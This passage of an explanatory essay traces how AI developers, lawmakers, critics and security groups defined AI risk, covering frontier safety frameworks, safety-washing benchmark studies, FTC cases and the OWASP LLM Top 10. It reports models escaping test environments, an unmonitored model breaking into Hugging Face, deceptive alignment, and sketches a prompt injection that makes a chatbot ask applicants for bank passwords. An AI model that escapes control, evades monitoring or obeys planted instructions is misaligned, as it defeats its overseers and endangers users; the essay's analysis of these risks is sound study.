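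Persuasion caused the most argument of any category. OpenAI dropped it from the Preparedness Framework in April 2025, when it introduced five criteria for tracking a category. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (impossible with the tools of 2021) and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit these criteria. The company would instead rely on rules against using its products for political manipulation, and on investigating influence campaigns after release. Its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, described the new version as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most.

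The last two criteria are probably the hardest for persuasion to meet. Governments and political parties ran propaganda campaigns long before 2021, and public opinion usually shifts slowly enough for opponents to respond. But OpenAI wrote and applied the criteria in the same document, and the second one excludes any danger that nobody can yet measure, however bad.

Fortune (2025) found AI safety experts divided over OpenAI's update. Several praised the company for clearer categories and for its attention to newer threats such as models that evade safeguards. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was among those who objected, accusing the company of quietly reducing its commitments. Oren Etzioni, former head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought that models were becoming more persuasive and that this was a bad time to downgrade the risk. Persuasion was the only category in which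 OpenAI had rated GPT-4o above "low" in 2024, and the "medium" rating it received did not prevent a release.

Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for much the same danger, covering models that people could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. The company said the addition built on its own research into how AI manipulates people. Two leading developers with similar products, and presumably similar evidence, had made opposite changes to how they treated this risk.

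In May 2026 OpenAI returned to persuasion in a second framework, published to meet its legal duties in California and Europe. According to OpenAI (2026), this framework covers harmful manipulation, along with cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The Preparedness Framework remained the basis for managing the most serious risks and still had no persuasion category.

Two companies downgraded self-replication as a risk. Anthropic's first policy required stronger safeguards for a model able to survive and spread on its own. In October 2024 the company turned this threshold into a "checkpoint" that only prompts more testing, explaining that the abilities it originally had in mind would not justify the stronger safeguards. Six months later, OpenAI moved replication to its research list because it thought the explanation of how harm would occur was not yet developed enough. It also moved nuclear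 and radiological threats to that list. Anthropic's thresholds covered nuclear and radiological weapons in 2025, but its current ones name only chemical and biological weapons.

OpenAI and Anthropic both gave more weight to AI that automates AI research. OpenAI rates a model High in self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. One of the two tests in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is whether models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Outsiders can hardly apply either test without the company's help, because the evidence comes from how its staff work.

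### A threshold that Anthropic kept redefining

Anthropic's other test for automated research is "dramatic acceleration", meaning progress at twice the usual rate, plausibly due in large part to AI. If Anthropic tripled both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms in a normal year, the combined gain would be 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times. Doubling researchers' productivity is not enough, because twice the effort doesn't necessarily bring twice the progress.

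An earlier wording could have had either of these meanings, and Anthropic (2026) chose the stricter one in April 2026. A July revision addressed another ambiguity. Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools doubled the pace of research but the loss of another source of progress kept the overall pace the same, since such a trend might continue without speeding up. It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

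Whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold soon depended on the details of its definition. METR examined the company's models as they stood on 15 July, a week after the second change took effect. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from them was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) points out that Anthropic had concluded the day before that its newest model did not meet it. The two statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's overall rate of progress.

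Anthropic also changed the protections it required once a model reached a threshold. In May 2025, eight days before releasing the first model covered by its third-level security standard, it excluded attacks by sophisticated insiders from that standard. It argued that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of users getting round a model's safeguards, and that the few employees who could steal a model made little difference. This may well be correct, but the timing made it look as though Anthropic had adjusted the standard to what it could meet.

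Anthropic then completely rewrote its policy in February 2026. The first version had committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The new one separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic will not commit to the second list unilaterally. Anthropic argues that if the most careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. OpenAI had allowed itself a similar exception in 2025, which applies if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection.

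Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, expected the company's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy to upset people. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy but admitted that readers could easily have taken the commitments as binding. The argument about careless rivals is serious, but it also favours any company that would prefer to keep training, and every developer can make it about the others. Anthropic kept a narrower promise to delay development if it has a clear lead, or if all its main rivals can show that they have strong protections.

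Anthropic made smaller revisions in April and May 2026, covering outside reviewers, how it updates its risk assessments between reports, and the definition of novel weapons. On 2 December, Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version as current.

Google DeepMind made fewer revisions. In February 2025 it added deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model hides its real goals. The latest version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), mainly adds a lower tier of warnings called "tracked capability levels". The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls these levels an improvement but the new governance section thin, because the company still relies mainly on its own judgment.

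OpenAI has promised the largest revision still to come. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that nobody was monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because OpenAI had underestimated the model's capabilities. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the 2025 version, had already warned that only the cybersecurity category would trigger safeguards against a misaligned model. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that it needed to go beyond the framework. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes that developers make a structured argument for safety, with evidence, before they continue any major frontier training run. OpenAI was still working on a framework to turn this proposal into rules.

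### The categories become law

Developers had already published definitions of AI risk when legislators needed them. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the developers' frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

The clearest European example is the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI from July 2025, which developers can sign to show how they comply with the AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models must assess four "systemic risks": chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The developers had already used versions of all four of these risk categories.

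The first draft by the experts who wrote the code, in November 2024, had a longer list of risks that also included large-scale discrimination and the automated use of models for AI research. The third draft, in March 2025, moved discrimination to a second list of risks that signatories need only consider. The final text requires signatories to consider effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole, including discrimination, privacy, democratic processes and the environment, but lets them decide whether any of these is a systemic risk. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested that the drafters were narrowing a law they had no authority to change.

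The drafters had a legal argument, because the Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker software can also discriminate. But the same definition mentions harm to fundamental rights, and a model that thousands of companies build into their products can spread one bias much further than a single employer's hiring tool. The EU's Digital Services Act also uses the term "systemic risk", but it requires the largest platforms to assess four categories of risk, including effects on fundamental rights. Google therefore has to assess how its search engine affects those rights, but it can decide that its AI model poses no systemic risk to them.

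California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers a narrower set of dangers and uses numerical thresholds to define them. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Its definitions differ a good deal from those the companies use.

| Source | How much harm | From what |
|---|---|---|
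| SB 53 | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident | Expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight; a model evading its developer's or user's control |
| EU code of practice | No fixed number | The four listed risks, plus any others the signatory identifies |
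| OpenAI, 2025 | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Biological and chemical threats; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Anthropic, 2026 | The most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI; automated research |

If a terrorist killed 200 people with a nerve agent after getting expert-level help from a model, the attack would be a catastrophe under SB 53, but it would fall well short of OpenAI's "severe harm" and even further short of Anthropic's "catastrophic risk". If a hospital chain's software underestimated how ill its black patients were, and 500 of them died over several years, none of the three definitions would cover the deaths, because they would result from many separate decisions and from none of the listed dangers. The imaginary welfare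 agency's wrong answers in Spanish are even further from these thresholds.

Both companies responded to the difference by keeping two sets of documents. In a footnote, Anthropic explains that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and deals with statutory definitions elsewhere. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties, says the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. OpenAI presents the separation as a way to go beyond the law, and its internal pauses arguably did. But if a state can fine a company for breaking its own published framework, the company also has a reason to put its more ambitious promises in a separate document.

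Some categories that the companies moved remain in law. SB 53 and the EU code both still include radiological and nuclear weapons, and the code also still includes manipulation. Once legislators have copied a category, a developer can no longer remove it just by publishing a new version.

### "Safety", "ethics" and "frontier"

People who study discrimination, surveillance and working conditions had objected to this vocabulary almost as soon as it appeared. In July 2023, *Science* published "AI safety on whose terms?" by Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, a sociologist who had led the White House science office. They noted that AI companies were investing in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products. Without dismissing the dangers of advanced AI, they argued that a technical programme could not deal with them, because they also depend on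 who builds a system, who controls it and what institutions surround it. Even a model that does what its owner wants can be dangerous if the owner has too much power. Lazar and Nelson concluded that no single group of experts, and certainly not technologists alone, should decide which harms matter.

Gina Helfrich objected to the word "frontier" in "The harms of terminology", published in *AI and Ethics* in 2024. The term "frontier AI" became popular in mid-2023. Researchers, several of them from AI companies, used it in a paper on regulating highly capable models that might endanger public safety. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum the same month the paper appeared, and the British government soon adopted the word. Helfrich argued that it helped people worried about human extinction direct attention towards a speculative event and away from harm already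 happening, and that it flattered the industry. In American history, the frontier was the edge of land that settlers described as empty and open to them, although other people lived there.

Developers and critics both did what Gieryn calls boundary work. Developers applied the term "safety" to the dangers they could test for and left most others to their usage policies and social research. Critics called the first group speculative and the harms they themselves studied real. The boundary also shifted in 2025, when one developer removed persuasion from its framework and another added it.

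Some of the reasons for treating severe risk as a separate field are practical and have nothing to do with status. To find out whether a model could help make a biological weapon, a developer needs biologists, secure facilities and sometimes officials who can handle classified information. The paired questions that researchers use to test for discrimination would not detect this danger. Researchers can count biased decisions after they occur, but they can't wait for evidence from engineered pandemics, because the aim is to prevent them. OpenAI defends its high bar for severe harm by arguing that the worst risks should get attention in proportion to their size, and Anthropic says it keeps its policy focused on the risks it considers most serious. Specialists responsible for every harm from AI might well spend most of their time on the common ones.

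The events of 2026 weaken Helfrich's description of these dangers as speculative. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that by September, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed that models under test had reached systems outside their test environments. Lazar and Nelson's argument holds up better. OpenAI had a category for cyberattacks and methods for monitoring when its models broke into Hugging Face, but it had left the model concerned unmonitored. This was as much a failure of the organisation's judgment as of a technical test. And virologists, like the engineers on JTC 21, have no special authority to decide how much danger the public should accept.

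The word "frontier" has since acquired a more technical meaning. Under SB 53, a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. This threshold is easier to debate than the metaphor, but it doesn't directly measure what a model can do.

### Renaming the public institutes

Governments also changed their vocabulary, but a new name did not always mean that their work had changed. Britain's public body for testing advanced AI had four names in less than two years: the Foundation Model Taskforce (from April 2023), the Frontier AI Taskforce (from September 2023), the AI Safety Institute (from November 2023) and the AI Security Institute (since February 2025).

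When announcing the last change of name, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that the institute's work would not change. The government also said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and gave it a new team on criminal misuse with the Home Office. The institute still studied weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Its researchers also continued some work not obviously related to "security", including a large experiment, published later in 2025, on how well chatbots change people's political opinions. The new name therefore suggested a bigger change than took place, although people who hoped the institute would examine discrimination had reason to be disappointed.

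The US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, kept the tests that developers had pioneered after the change of government in 2025, but dropped fairness. In March *Wired* reported that NIST had sent the institute's outside research partners a new agreement that removed the terms "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" and made reducing "ideological bias" a priority. In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It kept its voluntary testing agreements with developers and its concern with cyberattacks and with biological and chemical weapons. Its new duties included assessing foreign AI systems and opposing what the administration considered burdensome foreign regulation.

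On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump also asked Congress to put the term into law. The same day, six companies signed a voluntary White House safety accord that uses the term.

AI researchers already used "superintelligence" more specifically, to mean a system far more capable than people. OpenAI still uses it that way. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI's leaders argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. If agencies use nearly the same word for every AI product, officials will find it harder to write a rule that covers only systems far more capable than people. Changing the term does not change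 what an agency tests or buys, and existing statutes will keep the old term unless Congress amends them.

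## Safety-washing and attempts to measure it, 2022–2026

Some governments had stopped using the word "safety" by 2025, but it still helped companies reassure the public and helped researchers win grants. Critics already called its misuse "safetywashing". Scholl (2022) proposed the word, by analogy with greenwashing, in *Safetywashing*, a short post on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about catastrophic AI risk. The post's example of greenwashing was an oil company that spent little on a two-acre butterfly preserve in California and many millions on television advertisements featuring it. Its AI example was a start-up that planned to train models to use every software interface in the world and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl may have spread the term without inventing it, since one reader remembered hearing it among AI ethics researchers in 2018,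 when others were complaining of ethics washing.

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, replied to the post by proposing that researchers who claimed a paper reduced catastrophic risk should fill in a questionnaire explaining how. Another reader expected researchers to treat it like a university ethics form, bending their answers at the last minute to fit what they had already done.

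### Three meanings

People use "safety-washing" for at least three kinds of conduct, and the contractor behind the imaginary welfare chatbot could try all of them. It could make a false claim about its product by telling the agency that 99 percent of the Spanish answers are correct when the true figure is 92 percent. Its engineers could spend a year making the language model more capable overall, then publish the work as safety research because wrong answers also became rarer. Or it could pay for a telephone line that helps 20 Spanish speakers a week and spend far more on advertising the line than on running it.

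Testing the chatbot would show that its accuracy figure is false. To judge the engineers' paper, someone has to work out whether ordinary progress would have brought the same improvement. The telephone line is harder to criticise because it does help people and the advertisement may be entirely true, so the complaint is about proportion.

Forum readers also noticed a weakness in the analogy with greenwashing. Anyone with the right instruments can measure a factory's emissions, but researchers disagree about what makes AI safe. A team that reduces sexist answers may honestly call this safety work, while a team worried about human extinction may call it safety-washing. The accusation can then become part of the dispute over who gets to use the word "safety".

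### Turning the complaint into a number

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used measurement to try to settle one part of this argument, the relabelling of capability research as safety research. Hendrycks had the idea, and most of the authors worked at the Center for AI Safety. Their method estimates whether more capable models tend to score higher on a safety benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. If they do, a developer can report "safety progress" just by training a bigger model.

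They began with a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each of 12 capability benchmarks, covering skills such as school mathematics, medical exam questions and common-sense reasoning. They rescaled every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counted for more just because its scores were widely spread. Then they calculated the table's first principal component, which is the set of weights, one per benchmark, that gives the models' weighted totals the largest variance when the overall size of the weights is fixed. A model's capability score is the sum of its 12 rescaled results, each multiplied by its benchmark's weight. For model *i*, this is (*Bw*)ᵢ, where *B* is the rescaled table and *w* the weights.

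A single number summarizes these benchmarks fairly well because models that do well on one tend to do well on the others. It captured 70.8 percent of the variation among 26 chat models and 78.3 percent among 27 base models, which lack the further training that turns a model into an assistant. The chat models' scores ranged from −7.56 for a small Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

The researchers then collected the models' results on each safety benchmark, reversing the scale where necessary so that higher always meant safer. For each benchmark, they calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the models' safety and capability scores. This correlation runs from 1, when the two rankings are identical, to −1, when one is the reverse of the other. With *n* models and no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks.

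If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on capability, with 5 the most capable, and a safety test ranks them 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4, the differences in rank are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1. The squared differences add up to 2, so the rank correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Because the two orders are nearly the same, a company could probably climb the safety ranking by training a more capable model. But the result doesn't prove that capability causes the safer behaviour or that the test measures nothing else. It also doesn't show that the top model is safe, since all five could be dangerous. Ranks also leave out the size of the gaps between scores, and if the five scores are almost the same, a high rank is weak support for a company's safety claims.

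Now suppose the test ranks them 4, 2, 5, 1, 3. The differences are 3, 0, 2, 3 and 2, the squares add up to 26, and the correlation is 1 − 156/120 = −0.3. The more capable models did not tend to rank higher on this test. That makes the test harder to exploit by scaling up a model, but it doesn't show that the test measures safety. Five models can be ranked in 120 different orders, and 82 of those give a correlation at least this far from zero, so a test that assigned ranks at random would often give one too. Only five orders give a correlation of 0.9 or more.

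### Results at both ends

Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.4 as low. Among chat models, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. For comparison, the researchers note that scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at about 0.82. These are some of their results for chat models.

| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
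|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts; used in research on supervising models that outperform people | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Rejecting common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Making similar decisions about people from different groups | 0.33 |
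| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to get round safeguards | −0.31 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not falling back on stereotypes | −0.37 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help make weapons | −0.88 |

Around half of the benchmarks were closely correlated with capability. WMDP's correlation is strongly negative, mostly because the test counts correct answers about hazardous science as unsafe, and models with more general knowledge also tend to know more about subjects such as pathogens.

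Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, shows how the confusion arises. One model might always be 90 percent sure and right nine times in ten, while another is always 60 percent sure and right six times in ten. Both are perfectly calibrated. For these models, the Brier score, a common measure where lower is better, adds the calibration error to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the accuracy. The more accurate model therefore gets 0 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the less accurate one 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A developer could report this difference as better calibration when only accuracy had improved. Across the chat models, performance on the Brier score had a rank correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone.

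Ren and colleagues blame safety-washing on corporate public relations, grant applications, and a habit of treating whatever a famous safety researcher publishes as safety research. They criticise Google DeepMind for reporting its Gemma models' scores on one part of the bias benchmark BBQ as a safety result. BBQ includes that part, in which the text supplies the answers, only for comparison, and scores on it correlated with capability at 0.77.

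The study is also boundary work in Gieryn's sense. It defines AI safety research as work on goals that can be separated empirically from general capability. This leaves little room for scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise models that outperform them, which the study describes as popular at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The definition easily covers work on jailbreaks and weapons knowledge, and several of the researchers behind the study had helped build leading benchmarks for both. But the method did not simply favour their own benchmarks, because Hendrycks had also led the work on ETHICS.

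### Three objections

If a newer language model cuts the welfare chatbot's Spanish error rate from 8 to 3 percent, applicants benefit whether or not the engineers call their work safety. Ren and colleagues largely accept this, but they advise spending safety money on problems that better models won't solve and leaving the rest to the people building those models. The advice is sound if newer models keep reducing such errors and customers actually get them. Ren and colleagues also point out that the same progress adds to the knowledge WMDP tests for, so a developer that publishes only the improving scores gives a misleading picture of the total risk.

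The correlations also depend on which models are included, as readers pointed out in response to *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the researchers' summary of the study. Later models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, so the two could rise together without one causing the other. Someone could also lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing models that had received special safety treatment. A co-author agreed that the results depend on both the models and the capability benchmarks, and called correlations a practical starting point. The study's own figures support the objection, since the correlation on BBQ's ambiguous questions was 0.31 for base models and −0.37 for chat models.

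A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark valid either, as the lottery example suggests and Ren and colleagues say. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found an example in R-Judge, a test in which a model reads records of AI agents' actions and labels each one safe or unsafe. In their copy, 52.7 percent of the records were unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" therefore finds every unsafe record and is right 52.7 percent of the time. R-Judge's main score, F1, combines these two figures as 2 × 1 × 0.527/(1 + 0.527), which gives 0.69. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models.

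### Tests on newer models

Ren and colleagues used open models available by mid-2024, and developers have since released far more capable ones. Two 2026 studies address similar questions about newer models, though neither repeats the original calculation exactly.

Wang and colleagues tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four benchmarks for AI agents. They measured capability with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. Ren and colleagues had earlier analysed GPQA as a safety benchmark, because its creators meant it partly for research on oversight, and found that it had a correlation of 0.78 with capability. The same questions could therefore be used as evidence of either safety or capability, depending on the study.

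Their results support the objection about model choice. One R-Judge measure, the share of harmless records that a model correctly calls harmless, had a correlation with MMLU of 0.85 across the first nine models but 0.16 across 20. Under the 0.4 cutoff, the verdict on this measure would have flipped as the researchers added models. There also seemed to be a trade-off between that measure and AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks, but the correlation was −0.64 with seven models and 0.02 with 18.

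Some safety tests remained correlated after Wang and colleagues adjusted for the two capability tests. The correlation between AgentHarm and a separate jailbreak test was 0.72. Both measure willingness to help with harm, so this is reassuring about that behaviour but is little evidence about safety in general. Models with similar capability also differed in safety depending on who had made them. The study can't show why, but this is consistent with developers' choices mattering as well as scale. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, likewise concludes that capability and safety only partly improve together, and that training aimed at safety reduced vulnerability more than scaling alone would predict.

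*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) was a larger study, covering 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. The researchers checked whether benchmarks with the same label rank models similarly. Capability benchmarks generally did, but those labelled "refusal", "safety detection" or "bias" often did not. Rankings on ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability than to one another. More capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. The patterns held when the researchers analysed the 27 models released before October 2024 separately from the 26 released later.

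In one question from the bias benchmark BBQ, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must choose who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model may choose John because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly, and a model that reasons better will make fewer mistakes of both kinds. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. Desai and colleagues report that BBQ is often the only bias result in recent commercial model releases, so a developer can truthfully announce a better bias score when its model has mainly become better at reasoning.

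The scoring method mattered too. Benchmarks that use a language model as the judge resembled one another more than benchmarks on the same subject did. Desai and colleagues warn against treating every disagreement between benchmarks as a fault, because "bias" or "privacy" may cover several behaviours that need not vary together. Their work supports the suspicion that a safety label is a poor guide to what a test measures, but it gives less support to a permanent list of good and bad benchmarks. The results from Wang and colleagues count against such a list.

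Researchers have also applied the approach to other kinds of exaggeration. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers misstate what AI can do, cites the work of Ren and colleagues as the closest to its own method.

### What regulators prosecute

US regulators have concentrated on false claims about products, which they call "AI washing". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. According to the law firm Benesch, the FTC launched Operation AI Comply in September 2024 against companies that made misleading or unsupported claims about AI. In *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026), DLA Piper counted 13 such cases by late May 2026. Seven of the last eight concerned claims made to other businesses.

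Two of the cases come close to safety in the ordinary sense. The FTC alleged that Evolv Technologies made false claims about an AI security screening system, and that IntelliVision had no adequate basis for saying its facial recognition software was free of gender or racial bias. Both companies settled.

Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. Law360's *FTC Requires Co. To Cease Inaccurate AI Detection Claims* (2025) reports that independent testing found it 53 percent accurate on general content. According to DiResta's *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (2026), the FTC alleged that the company had trained the underlying model mainly on academic writing while telling customers it had used a much broader range of material. The final order forbids Workado from making false or unsupported claims.

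In the "Active Listening" case, a media conglomerate and two smaller firms claimed to target advertisements using conversations picked up by smart devices. The FTC alleged that they did not listen to any conversations and were reselling email lists at a large markup. The proposed orders would require them to pay $930,000 in total. Air AI, which the FTC accused of misleading small businesses about how much they would earn, agreed to an $18 million judgment, but CFO Dive reports that its operators will pay only $50,000 because they cannot afford the rest. None of these defendants is a frontier developer. The cases ended in settlements, so they show what the FTC was prepared to allege, but no court has ruled on how far a seller may exaggerate.

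The FTC has narrowed its approach. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told the FTC to review earlier cases that might burden innovation. In December 2025, the FTC cancelled an order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. The FTC now holds that the mere possibility of misuse does not make a tool illegal. DiResta describes the result as less enforcement against AI products and continued enforcement against lies about them.

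This approach suits a claim like Workado's. Both sides can test "98 percent accurate", and the FTC can ask the company for its evidence. IntelliVision's claim had no number, but "free of bias" is absolute, so a measurable gap between groups would contradict it. No particular test result would contradict "responsible", "trustworthy" or "built with safety in mind". Under American law, such language is puffery, meaning praise so vague that a reasonable buyer would not rely on it as fact. To challenge it, the FTC would first have to show that customers understood the words as a definite promise, and then that the promise was false.

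Benchmark scores fall between these extremes. A developer may truthfully say its model scored higher on BBQ while wrongly suggesting that the model has become less prejudiced. The FTC can act against misleading impressions as well as false statements, but it would need an accepted measure of prejudice to compare with the company's, and Desai and colleagues found that bias benchmarks often disagree. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (2026) finds no consistent criteria for identifying even AI washing, the broader term. The claim about the telephone line in the chatbot example would be almost impossible to prosecute, because the contractor really does run the line.

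A policy statement that the FTC proposed in July 2026 could extend its reach a little. DiResta explains that a wrong answer from an AI system would not in itself be deceptive, but a company could break the law by misrepresenting how likely wrong answers are, or by steering a system towards undisclosed aims that users would not reasonably expect. The contractor's claim of 99 percent accuracy in Spanish would plainly be at risk. If its lawyers told it to replace the figure with "reliable in every language", the advertisement would be less informative but legally safer.

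## Security vendors and industry analysts name product categories, 2023–2026

Cybersecurity companies had more precise terms for danger than "reliable" or "responsible". An attacker exploits a vulnerability, which is a weakness in a system. A control is anything that blocks the attack or limits the damage, a different meaning from the one accountants use. Once security companies had described AI risk as a list of attacks, they could offer a product for each. Buyers then faced dozens of products with similar descriptions, and many turned to industry analysts. Gartner, the largest analyst firm, sorts the products into categories and often invents the category names.

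### Ten risks for language models

The best-known list comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that has ranked the worst risks in web software since 2003. In 2023 it published its first Top 10 for applications built on large language models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that the third edition, from August 2026, again ranks "prompt injection" first.

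In a prompt injection, text that the model reads makes it behave in a way the developer did not intend. At the imaginary welfare agency, someone with access to the policy folder could add a page telling the chatbot to ask every applicant for a bank password. Ordinary database software can avoid a similar problem by sending commands and customers' text separately, so that it never mistakes one for the other. A language model receives both in a single stream. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told ReversingLabs, another vendor, that this is why every remedy lowers the chance of an attack but does not eliminate it.

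"Sensitive information disclosure" is second on OWASP's Top 10 for LLM applications. "Excessive agency", which means giving an AI system more tools, permissions or autonomy than its task needs, rose from sixth to third. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists the other seven. Three concern what goes into a system: compromised components from suppliers, poisoned data or models, and flaws in the numerical index that a model uses to look up text. The rest are misinformation, runaway use of computing resources, leaks of instructions that users are not meant to see, and careless handling of the model's output. In December 2025 OWASP added a separate Top 10 for agents, which are AI systems that can take actions such as running code or sending emails. According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, the new list begins with attackers changing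 an agent's goals, the misuse of tools, and the abuse of access rights.

Hundreds of volunteers contribute to the lists, including employees of companies that sell protection against the listed risks. Steve Wilson, who founded the language-model list, is chief AI and product officer at Exabeam, a security vendor. OWASP (2025) announced that the agent list also went to a review board with members from NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute.

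The project began selling sponsorships in November 2024, when OWASP (2024) named its first 11 sponsors, including Palo Alto Networks, Lakera and Lasso Security. OWASP's sponsorship form lists yearly prices from $7,500 for a small start-up to $35,000 for a large company. Sponsors get their logo in each document the project produces, joint webinars, and badges for their own websites. OWASP promises in *Become A Sponsor* that the money does not affect how the project is run, and no public record shows a sponsor paying to have a particular risk listed.

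Contributed labour probably influences OWASP's projects more than money does, as was the case on the European standards committee. Anyone may contribute, but a security vendor can pay its staff to do so. OWASP's *Partnership Opportunities* page invites prospective corporate supporters to "Shape Industry Standards" by contributing to its projects.

### A vote checked against 7,714 incidents

Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgment. In 2026 the project also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and found enough detail to classify 6,639 of them. It gave the practitioners' vote three-quarters of the weight and the incidents one-quarter. The project's leaders told practitioners that one noisy year of data should not outweigh their collective judgment.

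The rankings by practitioner vote and by incidents differed most on two risks. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a vendor's guide to the new edition, explains that prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten on incidents alone. Misinformation, which ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top by incidents, finished seventh.

Prompt injection could not have kept first place if the project had used a weighted average of ranks. It came first in the vote and eleventh in the incidents, so its average would have been 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Sensitive information disclosure ranked high on both measures and would have beaten it with an average of about 2. Presumably the project weighted scores instead, so that a large lead in the vote could make up for a low rank in the incidents.

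OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect", in which security teams work so hard against prompt injection that few successful attacks reach a public database. This may be true, but the count would also be low if such attacks were rarer than practitioners believe. Comparing similar systems with and without defences and counting blocked attempts would help to separate the two explanations. Security vendors hold much of that data and have a financial interest in the result.

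The welfare chatbot's false answer about cars best fits OWASP's misinformation entry. Following its advice to ground answers in authoritative and current sources would have removed the superseded rule from the folder, so the list does address harm without an attacker. None of the ten headings covers worse service for one group of people, though bias appears in the guidance as a possible result of prompt injection and as a cause of misinformation.

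### MITRE ATLAS and Google's framework

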